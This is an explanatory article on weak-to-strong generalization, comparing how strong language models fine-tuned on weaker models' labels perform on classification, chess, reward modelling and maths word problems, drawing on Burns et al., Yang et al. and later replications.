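# Why fine-tuning a strong model on a weak model's labels can work for classification and fail on hard reasoning

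## What does it mean to train a strong model on a weak model's labels?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable language model, trained on a less capable model's answers, becomes more accurate than that model. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples from one task. In the experiments described here, the weak model, or teacher, labels those examples, and the strong model, or student, trains on those labels.

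Students usually beat their teachers on classification tasks. On hard maths problems, where each label is a whole written solution, the gain is often very small, and researchers have reported that some students score below their teachers. The difference matters because the weak model in these experiments stands in for a human.

### Why researchers use a weak teacher

Developers steer current models largely by having people rate their outputs, then training the models to produce more of the kinds rated highly. This method depends on raters who can tell a good output from a bad one, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) argued that human raters will eventually be unable to. In its example, an assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and no reviewer can reliably judge whether the program does what the user wanted or is safe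 to run. *Trust Functions* (2026) raises the same concern about current language models, since they sometimes surpass human performance on complex tasks.

In 2023 nobody could easily test how well a person would supervise a superhuman model, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the person and a much larger model in place of the superhuman one. They kept the correct answers to measure the results.

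Training a strong model on a weak model's labels pushes the student to reproduce its teacher's labels, including the mistakes. A perfect imitator would score exactly what its teacher scores, which is why *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) still describes it as counterintuitive that a student can outperform its teacher. Pretraining gives the student a chance to do so, because a large model may already have most of what it needs to do the task well. In that case, the labels only have to elicit an existing ability by indicating which task the trainer has in mind, and flawed labels can do that.

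Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect in at least two ways. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may imitate a human supervisor more easily than the students in these experiments imitate a small model. Pretraining text also contains a great deal of human-level work on the tasks researchers use, whereas a superhuman model may never have trained on examples of superhuman work. Both differences could make the experiments look more encouraging than the situation they are meant to represent.

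### The procedure

Suppose a researcher has a set of training questions with correct answers. The experiment then runs as follows.

1. Split the questions into two halves.
2. Fine-tune the weak model on the first half, using the correct answers.
3. Have the weak model answer the questions in the second half. Its answers are the weak labels.
4. Fine-tune the strong model on the second half, using the weak labels.
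5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the strong model on the second half, using the correct answers.

The researcher then scores all three models on a separate set of test questions. Without the split, the teacher would label questions whose answers it had already trained on, and its labels would be more accurate than the ones it could give new questions. Burns and colleagues also kept related items together, so two questions about the same passage were always on the same side of the split.

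Naive fine-tuning means training the student on all the weak labels as they are, without changing the training objective. The fresh copy trained on correct answers is used only for comparison, because a person supervising a superhuman model would have no correct answers to train it on. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of models that predict which of two responses people prefer, uses the same three models and reserves the third for evaluation.

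Most of the maths work here uses two datasets. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, which has about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 high school competition problems with worked solutions and difficulty levels from 1 to 5.

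The models of 2021 scored between 3.0 and 6.9 percent on MATH, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 of a sample of 20 problems. Both GSM8K and MATH are now easy for frontier models. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a saturated legacy benchmark, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, among the tests that no longer separate the best systems well. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 do not report a MATH-500 score, although this may be for reasons other than saturation.

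Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, ran the procedure on both datasets. For MATH, they set aside 500 problems for testing and split the other 12,000 in half. GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems, so they added similar data to bring each half to 7,000. Their student was Llama2-70b, which has 70 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, or weights), and their teachers were three much smaller models, Gemma-2b, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b.

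### What the student trains on

In supervised fine-tuning, an algorithm takes a question with its label and adjusts the model's weights so that the label becomes more probable. The quantity it tries to reduce is the cross-entropy loss. For a class label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, the loss on one example is

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\sum_{c} q_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the student gives to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share that the label gives to it. A hard label gives everything to one class. A soft label keeps the teacher's own probabilities.

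The choice between hard and soft labels changes which predictions minimize the student's loss. If a teacher gives a review a 0.7 probability of being positive, the hard label is "positive", and the loss keeps falling as the student's probability for "positive" rises towards 1. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the student also predicts 0.7, where it is about 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A student that predicts 0.95 would have a loss of about 0.93, even if the review really is positive. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their language classification tasks.

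A worked solution, meaning a chain of written reasoning steps followed by a final answer, is a sequence of tokens, and the loss adds up over all of them:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the solution, $y_{<t}$ is the solution tokens before it, $T$ is the solution's length, and $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned their models on GSM8K this way.

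Yang and colleagues give an example of such a label. In the problem, John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has 10. The weak model adds 10 and 5 to get 15, but the right answer is 25. If this solution is in the training set, the student lowers its loss by giving more probability to the tokens of both the mistaken addition and the wrong answer.

Training on final answers alone would avoid the bad sum, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to answer GSM8K problems without intermediate steps, its accuracy dropped from 20.6 to 5.2 percent.

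A written solution normally acts as a hard label at every token, because the teacher picks one token at a time and the text doesn't record the probabilities behind each choice. The student's loss therefore treats a step that the teacher only just preferred to another the same as a step with a probability close to 1. Greedy decoding, also called sampling at temperature 0, always picks the most probable next token, while higher temperatures let less probable tokens through. Burns and colleagues used greedy decoding to produce the weak labels for their chess puzzles, and Yang and colleagues normally used it to score their maths models.

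Updating every weight in a 70-billion-parameter model takes a lot of memory, so many researchers use low-rank adaptation. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced it, freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are much smaller than $W_0$. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, the value used in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many. Yang and colleagues trained all the weights of their teachers but used LoRA for the student. Burns and colleagues also tried LoRA, hoping that a restricted update would stop the student from copying its teacher's errors, but found no improvement over naive fine-tuning.

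### Getting answers without training

A model can also attempt a task from a prompt, with no change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, set out the usual terms. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction or a question. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the question, and the model continues the pattern. GPT-3 typically received 10 to 100 examples, though later researchers often used fewer.

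Those examples can also come from the weak model. Yang and colleagues chose four of its solutions at random, regardless of whether they were correct, and put them in the strong model's prompt. These weak demonstrations use the same source of supervision as naive fine-tuning, but far less of it, and they don't change the strong model's weights.

### Four yardsticks

Three accuracies come straight out of the procedure. The weak floor is the teacher's own accuracy on the test. The strong ceiling is the accuracy of the copy that trained on correct answers. The trained student's accuracy usually lies somewhere between them, and Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR, to express where:

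$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{weak floor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak floor}}$$

A PGR of 1 means that the student performs as well after training on weak labels as it would after training on correct ones. A PGR of 0 means that it performs only as well as its teacher, and a negative PGR means that it performs worse.

The fourth yardstick is prompted accuracy, the strong model's score from a prompt alone. The formula leaves it out, which can hide a failure. The table gives three invented students, each with a weak floor of 60 percent, a strong ceiling of 80 percent and a prompted accuracy of 74 percent.

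| Trained student's accuracy | PGR | Points above or below the teacher | Points above or below prompted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0.90 | +18 | +4 |
| 70% | 0.50 | +10 | −4 |
| 55% | −0.25 | −5 | −19 |

The student at 70 percent beat its teacher by a wide margin and recovered half the gap, but the same model would have scored 74 percent without training on the weak labels. The training made it worse, and PGR alone doesn't show that.

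PGR is also a fraction, so it is very sensitive to small changes in the student's score when its denominator, the gap between the weak floor and the strong ceiling, is small. Suppose the floor is 10 percent, the ceiling is 14 and the student scores 9. The PGR is −0.25, the same as for the last student in the table, but on a test of 500 questions this student falls short of the floor by five questions instead of 25. Yang and colleagues found that the variation in PGR across their teachers offered no meaningful insight, and they reported plain accuracy in their main results.

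Their GSM8K experiment with Gemma-2b as the teacher shows how much the fourth yardstick can change the conclusion. Gemma-2b's own score, the weak floor, was 25.17 percent. After naive fine-tuning on Gemma-2b's solutions, Llama2-70b scored 29.04 percent, almost four points above the teacher, for a PGR of about 0.08. With four of Gemma-2b's solutions in its prompt and no training, Llama2-70b scored 56.48 percent. The same formula would give a PGR of roughly 0.67 for that score.

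How bad naive fine-tuning looks depends on the prompt it is compared with. Llama2-70b's best zero-shot score on GSM8K, obtained with the added cue "Let's think step by step", was only 18.35 percent. Naive fine-tuning scored about 11 points above that, but about 27 points below the same model prompted with weak demonstrations. The second comparison seems fairer because both methods had access to the same teacher and neither had any correct answers for the student. However, the prompted score depends on the choice of demonstrations, and a more carefully selected set raised it from 56.48 to 64.06 percent. In chess, Burns and colleagues found that some students of very weak teachers failed even the easier comparison, scoring below the same model's zero-shot accuracy.

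## How well does it work on classification, chess and reward modelling?

OpenAI published the first large set of results in December 2023. Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had been pretrained but not tuned further. The largest, GPT-4, took roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. These models are long out of date, so the results are a starting point to check against later work with open models.

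### Three tasks with short labels

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. Burns and colleagues turned all of them into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice item became several question-and-answer pairs, each labelled 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. They balanced the classes, so guessing scores 50 percent. They also replaced the language model's last layer, which normally scores every token in its vocabulary, with one with two outputs. The student then trained on the teacher's soft labels for up to two epochs (full passes through the data).

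In the chess task, the prompt is the list of moves that led to a position, and the label is the best next move. The teacher trained on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000. The model writes its answer as text, as it would in a maths problem, but the answer is only one move. The pretraining data included games by fairly strong players (rated 1800 or higher), so the models had already learned some chess. However, those games record the moves people played, which were not necessarily the best ones.

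A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Its training data consists of conversations with two possible responses and a human judgement of which is better. If $r(d,c)$ is the score for response $c$ in conversation $d$, the model's probability that people prefer the second response is

$$p = \sigma\big(r(d,c_2) - r(d,c_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

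A lead of one point, for example, gives a probability of about 0.73. The student trained on the weak reward model's probabilities as soft labels. OpenAI used its own data from training ChatGPT's reward models, so outsiders can't rerun this part of the study.

### What naive fine-tuning recovered

Students beat their teachers in nearly every combination of task and model size, but the margins differed a great deal.

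| Task | PGR after naive fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | No clear improvement |

Part of the fall in chess comes from the formula, because a larger student has a higher ceiling and the same accuracy then counts as a smaller share of the gap. But accuracy also levelled off as students grew, and may have declined at the largest sizes. Burns and colleagues got better results by training in stages. The weak model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which labelled new puzzles for a still larger one. With two intermediate models, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student.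 This suggests that much of the difficulty came from the large difference between teacher and student.

In reward modelling, the students usually scored higher than their teachers, but they missed about 90 percent of the improvement that correct labels would have given them. It is defensible to call this either a success or a failure, and sources differ. The paper's abstract includes reward modelling among the settings in which students consistently outperform their teachers, and *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* cites the paper, with three others, for encouraging results in areas that include preference optimization. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that later repeated the language experiments, says the results showed generalization on language and chess "but not reward modeling".

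Fine-tuning looks less effective when compared with prompting, and not only in chess, where some students fell below their own zero-shot scores. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues put five examples with weak labels in the strong model's prompt. This worked badly for small students but matched or beat naive fine-tuning for the largest. So a PGR above 50 percent on language tasks doesn't show that fine-tuning was the best use of the weak labels. Burns and colleagues suspect the comparison favours prompting, because the pretraining text probably contained material much like these tasks.

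Wrong labels may not be the only reason for the poor chess results. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct moves for easy puzzles only. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on hard puzzles they did no better than with a zero-shot prompt, and sometimes slightly worse.

### How much of the teacher does the student copy?

With unlimited data, naive fine-tuning should produce a perfect imitator. To see how close a real student comes, we can split the test questions into those the teacher gets right and those it gets wrong. Let $a$ be the teacher's accuracy, $r$ the share of its correct labels that the student matches, and $e$ the share of its wrong labels that the student matches. With two classes,

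$$\text{student accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-e)$$

$$\text{agreement with teacher} = a\,r + (1-a)\,e$$

Suppose a hypothetical teacher labels two-class questions correctly 70 percent of the time, and its student reproduces 95 percent of the correct labels and 70 percent of the wrong ones. The student agrees with the teacher on 87.5 percent of questions but gets 75.5 percent right, 5.5 points more than the teacher. Having only two classes makes this improvement easier, because a student that rejects a wrong label is left with the right one. In chess, a student that rejects a bad move still has to find the best move among all the legal ones.

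If the teacher is right on 70 percent of questions, a student that was always right would agree with it on exactly 70 percent. Any agreement above the teacher's accuracy therefore means the student is copying errors. Burns and colleagues found this excess agreement, which was often noticeable, on all three tasks after naive fine-tuning.

Copying also increased during training. When the gap between the models was small, the student's accuracy on the reward-modelling test usually rose throughout. When the gap was large, it often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student had seen each example at most once by then, so it can't have been memorizing individual examples over repeated passes. It was more likely learning the pattern of its teacher's mistakes.

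To estimate how much overfitting hurt the student, Burns and colleagues used the correct test answers to pick the best moment to stop training. Stopping then would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR on reward modelling. On language tasks, it would have added about 15 points compared with the end of training, or 10 compared with stopping when the student best matched the weak labels on held-out questions. A real supervisor couldn't identify that moment without the correct answers, and picking the best of many noisy scores slightly overstates the benefit. Adding a loss term that rewards the student's confidence in its own predictions considerably reduced overfitting on language tasks.

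On language tasks and reward modelling, larger students agreed less with their teachers, even though they had more capacity to fit the teachers' labels, including the wrong ones. On language tasks, agreement dropped most on questions the teacher got wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty fitting a smaller model's errors when it has only limited data.

In chess, larger students also agreed less with the teacher overall, but their PGR was lower. Disagreeing with the teacher helps only when the student has a better answer.

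### Errors that are easy or hard to copy

Human supervisors' errors may be easier to copy than a small model's, so Burns and colleagues also built teachers with errors of known kinds.

The simplest experiment used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input while the network's weights stay fixed. Each question from SciQ, a science dataset, was represented as a long list of activations from one model. The teacher probe used only the first part of the list, and the student probe used all of it. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher exactly by ignoring the extra activations, and it performed barely better than the teacher.

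They then made a second set of labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. Students trained on these labels scored far above the labels' own accuracy. This follows from the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a random 30 percent of labels are wrong. About 70 percent of the labels for any given kind of question are still right, so the loss is lowest when the student gives the correct class a probability of about 0.7. With enough data, the student learns to do this and picks the correct class despite the errors.

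A third version randomly flipped some of the labels from a probe that used 300 activations. The student was roughly as accurate as that probe without the flips. It had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, which follow a learnable pattern.

The location of the label errors also mattered when whole models were fine-tuned. Each dataset was given several sets of labels that were equally accurate but had errors in different places, for example on the longest questions, on the shortest, or on those where the strong ceiling model was least confident. PGR varied widely between these sets. When the errors fell on the longest questions, a pattern that is easy to learn, the student overfitted much faster than it did with a real weak model's labels. With random errors, its accuracy often improved throughout training.

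In the most extreme case, every prompt included a sentence stating the teacher's answer, so the student could match the teacher's labels just by reading them. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, even though the labels were exactly as accurate as before. A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a student will gain from it, unless you also know how the teacher's errors are distributed and whether the student can predict them.

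### Does the strong model already represent the task?

Burns and colleagues give salience as the other half of the explanation. A concept is salient if the model's internal activations already represent it in a form that is easy to use. If the student already represents the difference between true and false answers this way, it has a simple way to fit most of the labels. It would have to learn something more complicated to fit the teacher's mistakes as well.

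If this is right, making a concept more salient should improve the results, even with no better labels. In a test on reward modelling, the strong model was first trained to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without information about which responses people preferred, and then trained on the weak labels. The extra training raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the strong ceiling model had it too. Combined with stopping training at the ideal moment, it brought PGR to 30 or 40 percent. The test is imperfect because people or stronger models wrote some of the responses, and the strong model may have learned from their quality.

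Linear probes provide more direct evidence. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained with correct labels on the original model's activations scored 72 percent on average, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 percent. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe with correct ones, the probe scored 78 percent. This closes 60 percent of the gap between those two scores and is noticeably better than the naive student's result. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's activations, even though the student's own outputs didn't fully reflect this. The method can't be used without correct labels to train the probe, but the result suggests that weak labels can improve a student more than its test score shows.

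Burns and colleagues ran an experiment on images to address the concern that the language models had already met these tasks in their pretraining text. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised linear probes on two DINO models, which were pretrained on images without class labels. AlexNet scored 56.6 percent, and the students scored 60.7 and 64.2 percent, against ceilings of 63.7 and 74.9 percent. The students recovered 58 and 42 percent of the gap between AlexNet and their ceilings, even though the class labels can't have leaked in during pretraining.

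### Do the results hold for open models?

The original gains replicate for language classification. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to teach Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets. Four were uninformative because every model scored near-perfectly, and PGR was positive on all of the other 21. Unlike the original experiment, EleutherAI measured performance by ROC AUC rather than accuracy, and its default training included the confidence term. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The confidence term probably made little difference at this size. It beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

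EleutherAI also tried to improve on this by retraining fresh students on the first student's labels, using other loss functions, and dropping examples where a probe strongly disagreed with the weak label. None of these gave a consistent gain. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly everything a model of this size has learned about these tasks. I don't think that can extend to the largest models of 2023, which recovered only about half the gap.

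*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) covered more models, with four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the original datasets. It also used the confidence term in training. Over the 180 runs, the students averaged 75.1 percent before training and 82.5 percent after, a gain of 7.4 points. Their teachers averaged 79.2 percent and the strong ceilings 86.3 percent, so the averages give a PGR of about 0.46.

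Goel and colleagues' results complicate the salience account. On questions that the teacher got wrong and the ceiling model got right, students scored 71.9 percent, as expected if training draws out what the strong model already knows. But students still scored 42.2 percent on questions that the ceiling model got wrong and the teacher got right, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passing from teacher to student. Gains were also larger when the two models made different mistakes before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the models.

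A smaller experiment in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) also found gains. On four datasets, larger GPT-2 models always had a lower test loss than the small GPT-2 that taught them, although only the final classification layers were trained. Gains can be much smaller when the test text differs in kind from the training text. In this setting, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports a naive PGR of about 11 percent for a Llama pair and 30 percent for a Qwen pair.

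Reward modelling remains the least reliable of the three tasks. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested naive fine-tuning on six public preference datasets. The teacher was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, and Qwen3-1.7B for a Qwen3-8B student. The table shows the student's accuracy minus its teacher's, in percentage points, on test data from the same dataset used for training.

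| Dataset | Llama: gain | Llama: PGR | Qwen: gain | Qwen: PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | +1.71 | 32% | −3.06 | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | +3.13 | 99% | +0.45 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | +1.74 | 73% | −0.41 | −89% |
| Anthropic Harmless | +3.09 | 123% | +1.48 | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | +4.91 | 146% | +0.82 | about 1,000% |
| RAIL | +1.03 | 56% | −0.51 | −19% |

Most of the extreme PGRs occur because the denominator, the gap between teacher and ceiling, is tiny. On Anthropic Helpful, the Qwen teacher scored 71.05 percent and the ceiling 71.31. That gap is about a quarter of a point, but each score varied by more than half a point between training runs. The gains in points are easier to interpret. All six Llama students beat their teachers by one to five points, but three of the six Qwen students scored below theirs.

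*Automated Alignment Researchers*, a 2026 study by Anthropic, used a wider gap between teacher and student. The teacher was Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen 3-4B-Base, trained on a dataset of chat preferences. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four of the most promising existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, not far above what OpenAI's naively trained students reached in 2023. AI agents searching for better methods then raised the PGR to 0.97.

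Two of the three Qwen losses are about half a point, small enough to be noise. The third, on HelpSteer3, is harder to dismiss because it is about three points, and scores there vary by about 0.7 points between runs. The teacher scored 75.74 percent, the student 72.68 and the ceiling 79.23. A student can therefore finish below its teacher even when each label is a single preference between two responses.

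## What happens when the labels are worked solutions to maths problems?

Llama2-70b beat its teacher in five of Yang and colleagues' six maths experiments, but it never recovered as much as a quarter of the gap between the weak floor and the strong ceiling. The largest students in OpenAI's language classification experiments often recovered more than half of the gap.

Yang and colleagues expected maths to be harder because guessing helps little. Someone who guesses on a balanced yes-or-no task gets about half the questions right, but a maths solution needs several correct steps, each building on the ones before it. The confidence term that reduced overfitting in classification also doesn't extend naturally to free-text solutions, because Burns and colleagues designed it for tasks with a fixed set of classes.

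### Students finish close to their teachers

Each teacher generated a solution to every question in the student's half of the data, and Llama2-70b trained on all of them. Training ran for two epochs on GSM8K and three on MATH. The test sets had 1,319 problems for GSM8K and 500 for MATH. The strong ceilings were 71.95 percent on GSM8K and 17.80 percent on MATH.

The last column of the table shows Llama2-70b's accuracy without fine-tuning, when its prompt contains four of the same teacher's solutions. All figures are percentages.

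| Dataset | Teacher | Weak floor | Trained student | PGR | Prompted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2b | 25.17 | 29.04 | 8.27 | 56.48 |
| GSM8K | Llama2-7b | 33.81 | 42.38 | 22.47 | 59.06 |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7b | 59.51 | 61.33 | 14.63 | 61.56 |
| MATH | Gemma-2b | 11.60 | 10.00 | −25.81 | 12.60 |
| MATH | Llama2-7b | 4.40 | 5.80 | 10.45 | 11.40 |
| MATH | Mistral-7b | 13.60 | 14.40 | 19.05 | 11.80 |

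The students' scores follow their teachers' scores closely. On GSM8K, all three students started as the same model and trained on the same number of questions, but they scored from 29 to 61 percent. Their teachers scored from 25 to 60 percent. On MATH, every student scored within two points of its teacher.

Similar scores don't prove that the students repeat their teachers' particular mistakes, since two models can both score 29 percent while failing on different problems. We would need agreement measurements like the ones Burns and colleagues made on their three tasks to settle that. But the same model reaches 72 percent on GSM8K when it trains on correct solutions, so something about Gemma-2b's solutions limited it to 29 percent, and copying is the obvious possible cause.

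Llama2-7b's students gained the most on both datasets, 8.57 points on GSM8K and 1.40 on MATH. Llama2-7b is the only teacher from the student's own model family, so its way of writing solutions may have suited the student better, but three teachers are too few to tell. Goel and colleagues' classification results would suggest the opposite, because their students gained more when teacher and student made different mistakes.

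On MATH, these differences are only a few problems. Llama2-7b's student solved seven more than its teacher, and Mistral-7b's student solved four more. Gemma-2b's student solved 50 while its teacher solved 58, a difference that might be due to chance.

### How wrong were the labels?

Most of the MATH solutions that the students trained on were wrong. Only 644 of Gemma-2b's 6,000 solutions (about 11 percent) and 861 of Mistral-7b's (about 14 percent) ended in the right answer. Llama2-7b was weaker still, and solved three of the 43 test problems at the easiest level (about 7 percent).

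Classification has no real equivalent to a teacher that is right only 11 percent of the time. On a balanced two-class task, reversing that teacher's labels would make 89 percent of them correct. The labels for classification and MATH therefore differ in accuracy as well as in form, and either difference could explain the poor results.

GSM8K offers a little evidence that low label accuracy isn't the whole explanation. If Mistral-7b did about as well on the training questions as on the test, about 60 percent of its solutions were right. That isn't high, but it is within the range of a poor classification teacher, and Mistral-7b's student still recovered only 15 percent of the gap.

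Another weakness of the MATH experiments is that two of the three weak models weren't much weaker than the strong one. Each weak model had trained on 6,000 correct solutions, while the prompted Llama2-70b had trained on none. Mistral-7b scored 13.60 percent, higher than the 11.80 percent Llama2-70b scored with Mistral-7b's solutions in its prompt. Gemma-2b scored only one point below the model it was supervising. Neither pairing closely resembles a person supervising a superhuman system, and one of them produced the only negative PGR.

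Llama2-7b was clearly weaker than the student, scoring 4.40 percent against the student's prompted accuracy of 11.40 percent. Of the MATH pairings, this one best fits the analogy, and it is also the one where the trained student fell furthest below its prompted accuracy. After training, the student scored 5.80 percent, about half of what it scored when prompted.

MATH was also very hard for the student. Even the copy of Llama2-70b trained on correct solutions solved only 43.40 percent of the problems at least once in ten attempts, compared with 94.16 percent on GSM8K. If weak labels work by bringing out what the strong model already represents, Llama2-70b may have had little for any label to bring out on more than half of the MATH test.

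### Four solutions in a prompt, or thousands in training

With Gemma-2b as its teacher, Llama2-70b scored 27 points lower on GSM8K than it did with prompting. The loss was about 17 points with Llama2-7b as the teacher and practically nothing with Mistral-7b.

Replacing Gemma-2b with Mistral-7b as the source of the solutions raised the student's score by 32 points when it was trained on them, but by only five when it was prompted with four of them. The quality of the solutions therefore mattered much more for training than for prompting.

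The demonstrations hardly needed to be right. Llama2-70b scored 11.40 percent on MATH with four randomly chosen Llama2-7b solutions in its prompt, compared with 7.20 percent zero-shot. If Llama2-7b was as accurate on the training questions as on the test questions, there was an 84 percent chance that all four solutions were wrong.

Worked examples may help mainly by showing the model what kind of text to produce. Llama2-70b was pretrained to continue text, and a question alone gives it little indication that it should write a step-by-step solution with the answer at the end. Its zero-shot scores were lower without the "Let's think step by step" cue, at 12.36 percent on GSM8K and 6.40 percent on MATH. Yang and colleagues take these poor scores as a sign that the model has abilities that have not yet been drawn out. A worked example can show the model the expected format even if the arithmetic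 is wrong.

Naive fine-tuning gives the same instruction, which is presumably why five of the six students beat the zero-shot score. The exception was Llama2-7b's MATH student, which solved 29 problems, seven fewer than the same model solved zero-shot with the cue. Fine-tuning also adjusts the weights to make thousands of wrong solutions more probable.

Training beat prompting only once, when Mistral-7b was the teacher on MATH. That student solved 72 problems, compared with 59 for the prompted model. Mistral-7b was the only teacher that did better than the prompted Llama2-70b. The six results suggest that naive fine-tuning moves the student's accuracy away from what it could have reached with a prompt and towards its teacher's, so a poor teacher causes a large loss and a good enough one produces a small gain.

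### A newer student on harder problems

The same pattern appears in an experiment with newer models. Yang and colleagues used Llama3-8b-instruct to supervise Llama3-70b on OlympicArena, a benchmark of very difficult problems from several disciplines. They kept only the English questions and excluded code generation and a category that needs expert marking, which left 6,020 training questions and 313 test questions.

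Llama3-8b-instruct scored 11.82 percent, and its student, Llama3-70b, scored 12.46 percent after naive fine-tuning, a gain of two questions. With four of the teacher's solutions in its prompt instead, Llama3-70b scored only 8.63 percent, 12 questions fewer than after fine-tuning, so this time training was the better use of the weak solutions.

However, the smaller model's developers had already tuned it to follow instructions, whereas Llama3-70b had only been pretrained. On this test the "weak" model was therefore stronger than the prompted "strong" one, as Mistral-7b was on MATH, and the student again scored close to its teacher. The training questions came without answers, so Yang and colleagues couldn't train the ceiling model needed to calculate PGR.

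Yang and colleagues moved to OlympicArena because Llama3-70b already showed most of what it could do on GSM8K and MATH when given examples in its prompt. In those earlier tests, updating the model's weights brought marginal gains or made it worse, which they attribute to unstable training.

That observation makes the prompting comparison harder to interpret, because if training is unstable, a student can lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to its teacher's mistakes. It also suggests that the large gains over zero-shot scores in the Llama2 experiments depended on the model doing badly without examples. A newer model has less to gain from learning the format, but learning the teacher's errors can hurt its accuracy just as much.

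### Students that already knew how to answer

The second set of maths results comes from *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini as students. OpenAI had already trained both to answer questions as chatbots, so neither needed worked examples to show it what a solution looks like.

The weak solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems came from Yang and colleagues' experiments, with the same three model families as teachers. Reusing them makes the comparison between students cleaner, but the two studies aren't fully independent, because anything peculiar about those solutions would affect both.

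Somerstep and colleagues fine-tuned the students through OpenAI's service and compared them with models that had not been fine-tuned. They used GPT-4o to mark each response several times and averaged the scores. A response earned a point only if both its reasoning and its final answer matched the answer key. This test is stricter than checking only the final number, and it relies on a language model to assess whether the reasoning matches, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Yang and colleagues' accuracies.

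GPT-3.5-Turbo did not improve on its original accuracy with any of the three teachers on either dataset. Somerstep and colleagues report that naive fine-tuning made it substantially worse in many cases. GPT-4o-mini improved only slightly when trained on solutions that the strong model had rewritten, and it did worse with naive fine-tuning.

Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has truly occurred only if the student beats the same strong model without any weak supervision, whereas Burns and colleagues mainly asked whether the student beat its teacher. GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline is a failure by the first standard, but it doesn't show that the model fell below the models that taught it, which is what a negative PGR would mean.

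Somerstep and colleagues' test is more useful for deciding whether to train on weak labels, because training is pointless if it leaves the model worse than before. But the result depends on how the untrained model's performance is measured. Llama2-70b passes in five of Yang and colleagues' six experiments when compared with its zero-shot scores, but in only one when compared with its scores with weak demonstrations. A chatbot's zero-shot score is probably much closer to its real ability, which would explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo had so little to gain.

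### Errors in other kinds of writing

A student can also learn errors from written labels outside maths. In another experiment, Somerstep and colleagues had weak models answer 100 general questions in the style of a pirate, then trained the strong models on the answers. They chose this task because an answer to a film question, for example, can sound like a pirate whether it is right or wrong. GPT-4o scored style and accuracy separately.

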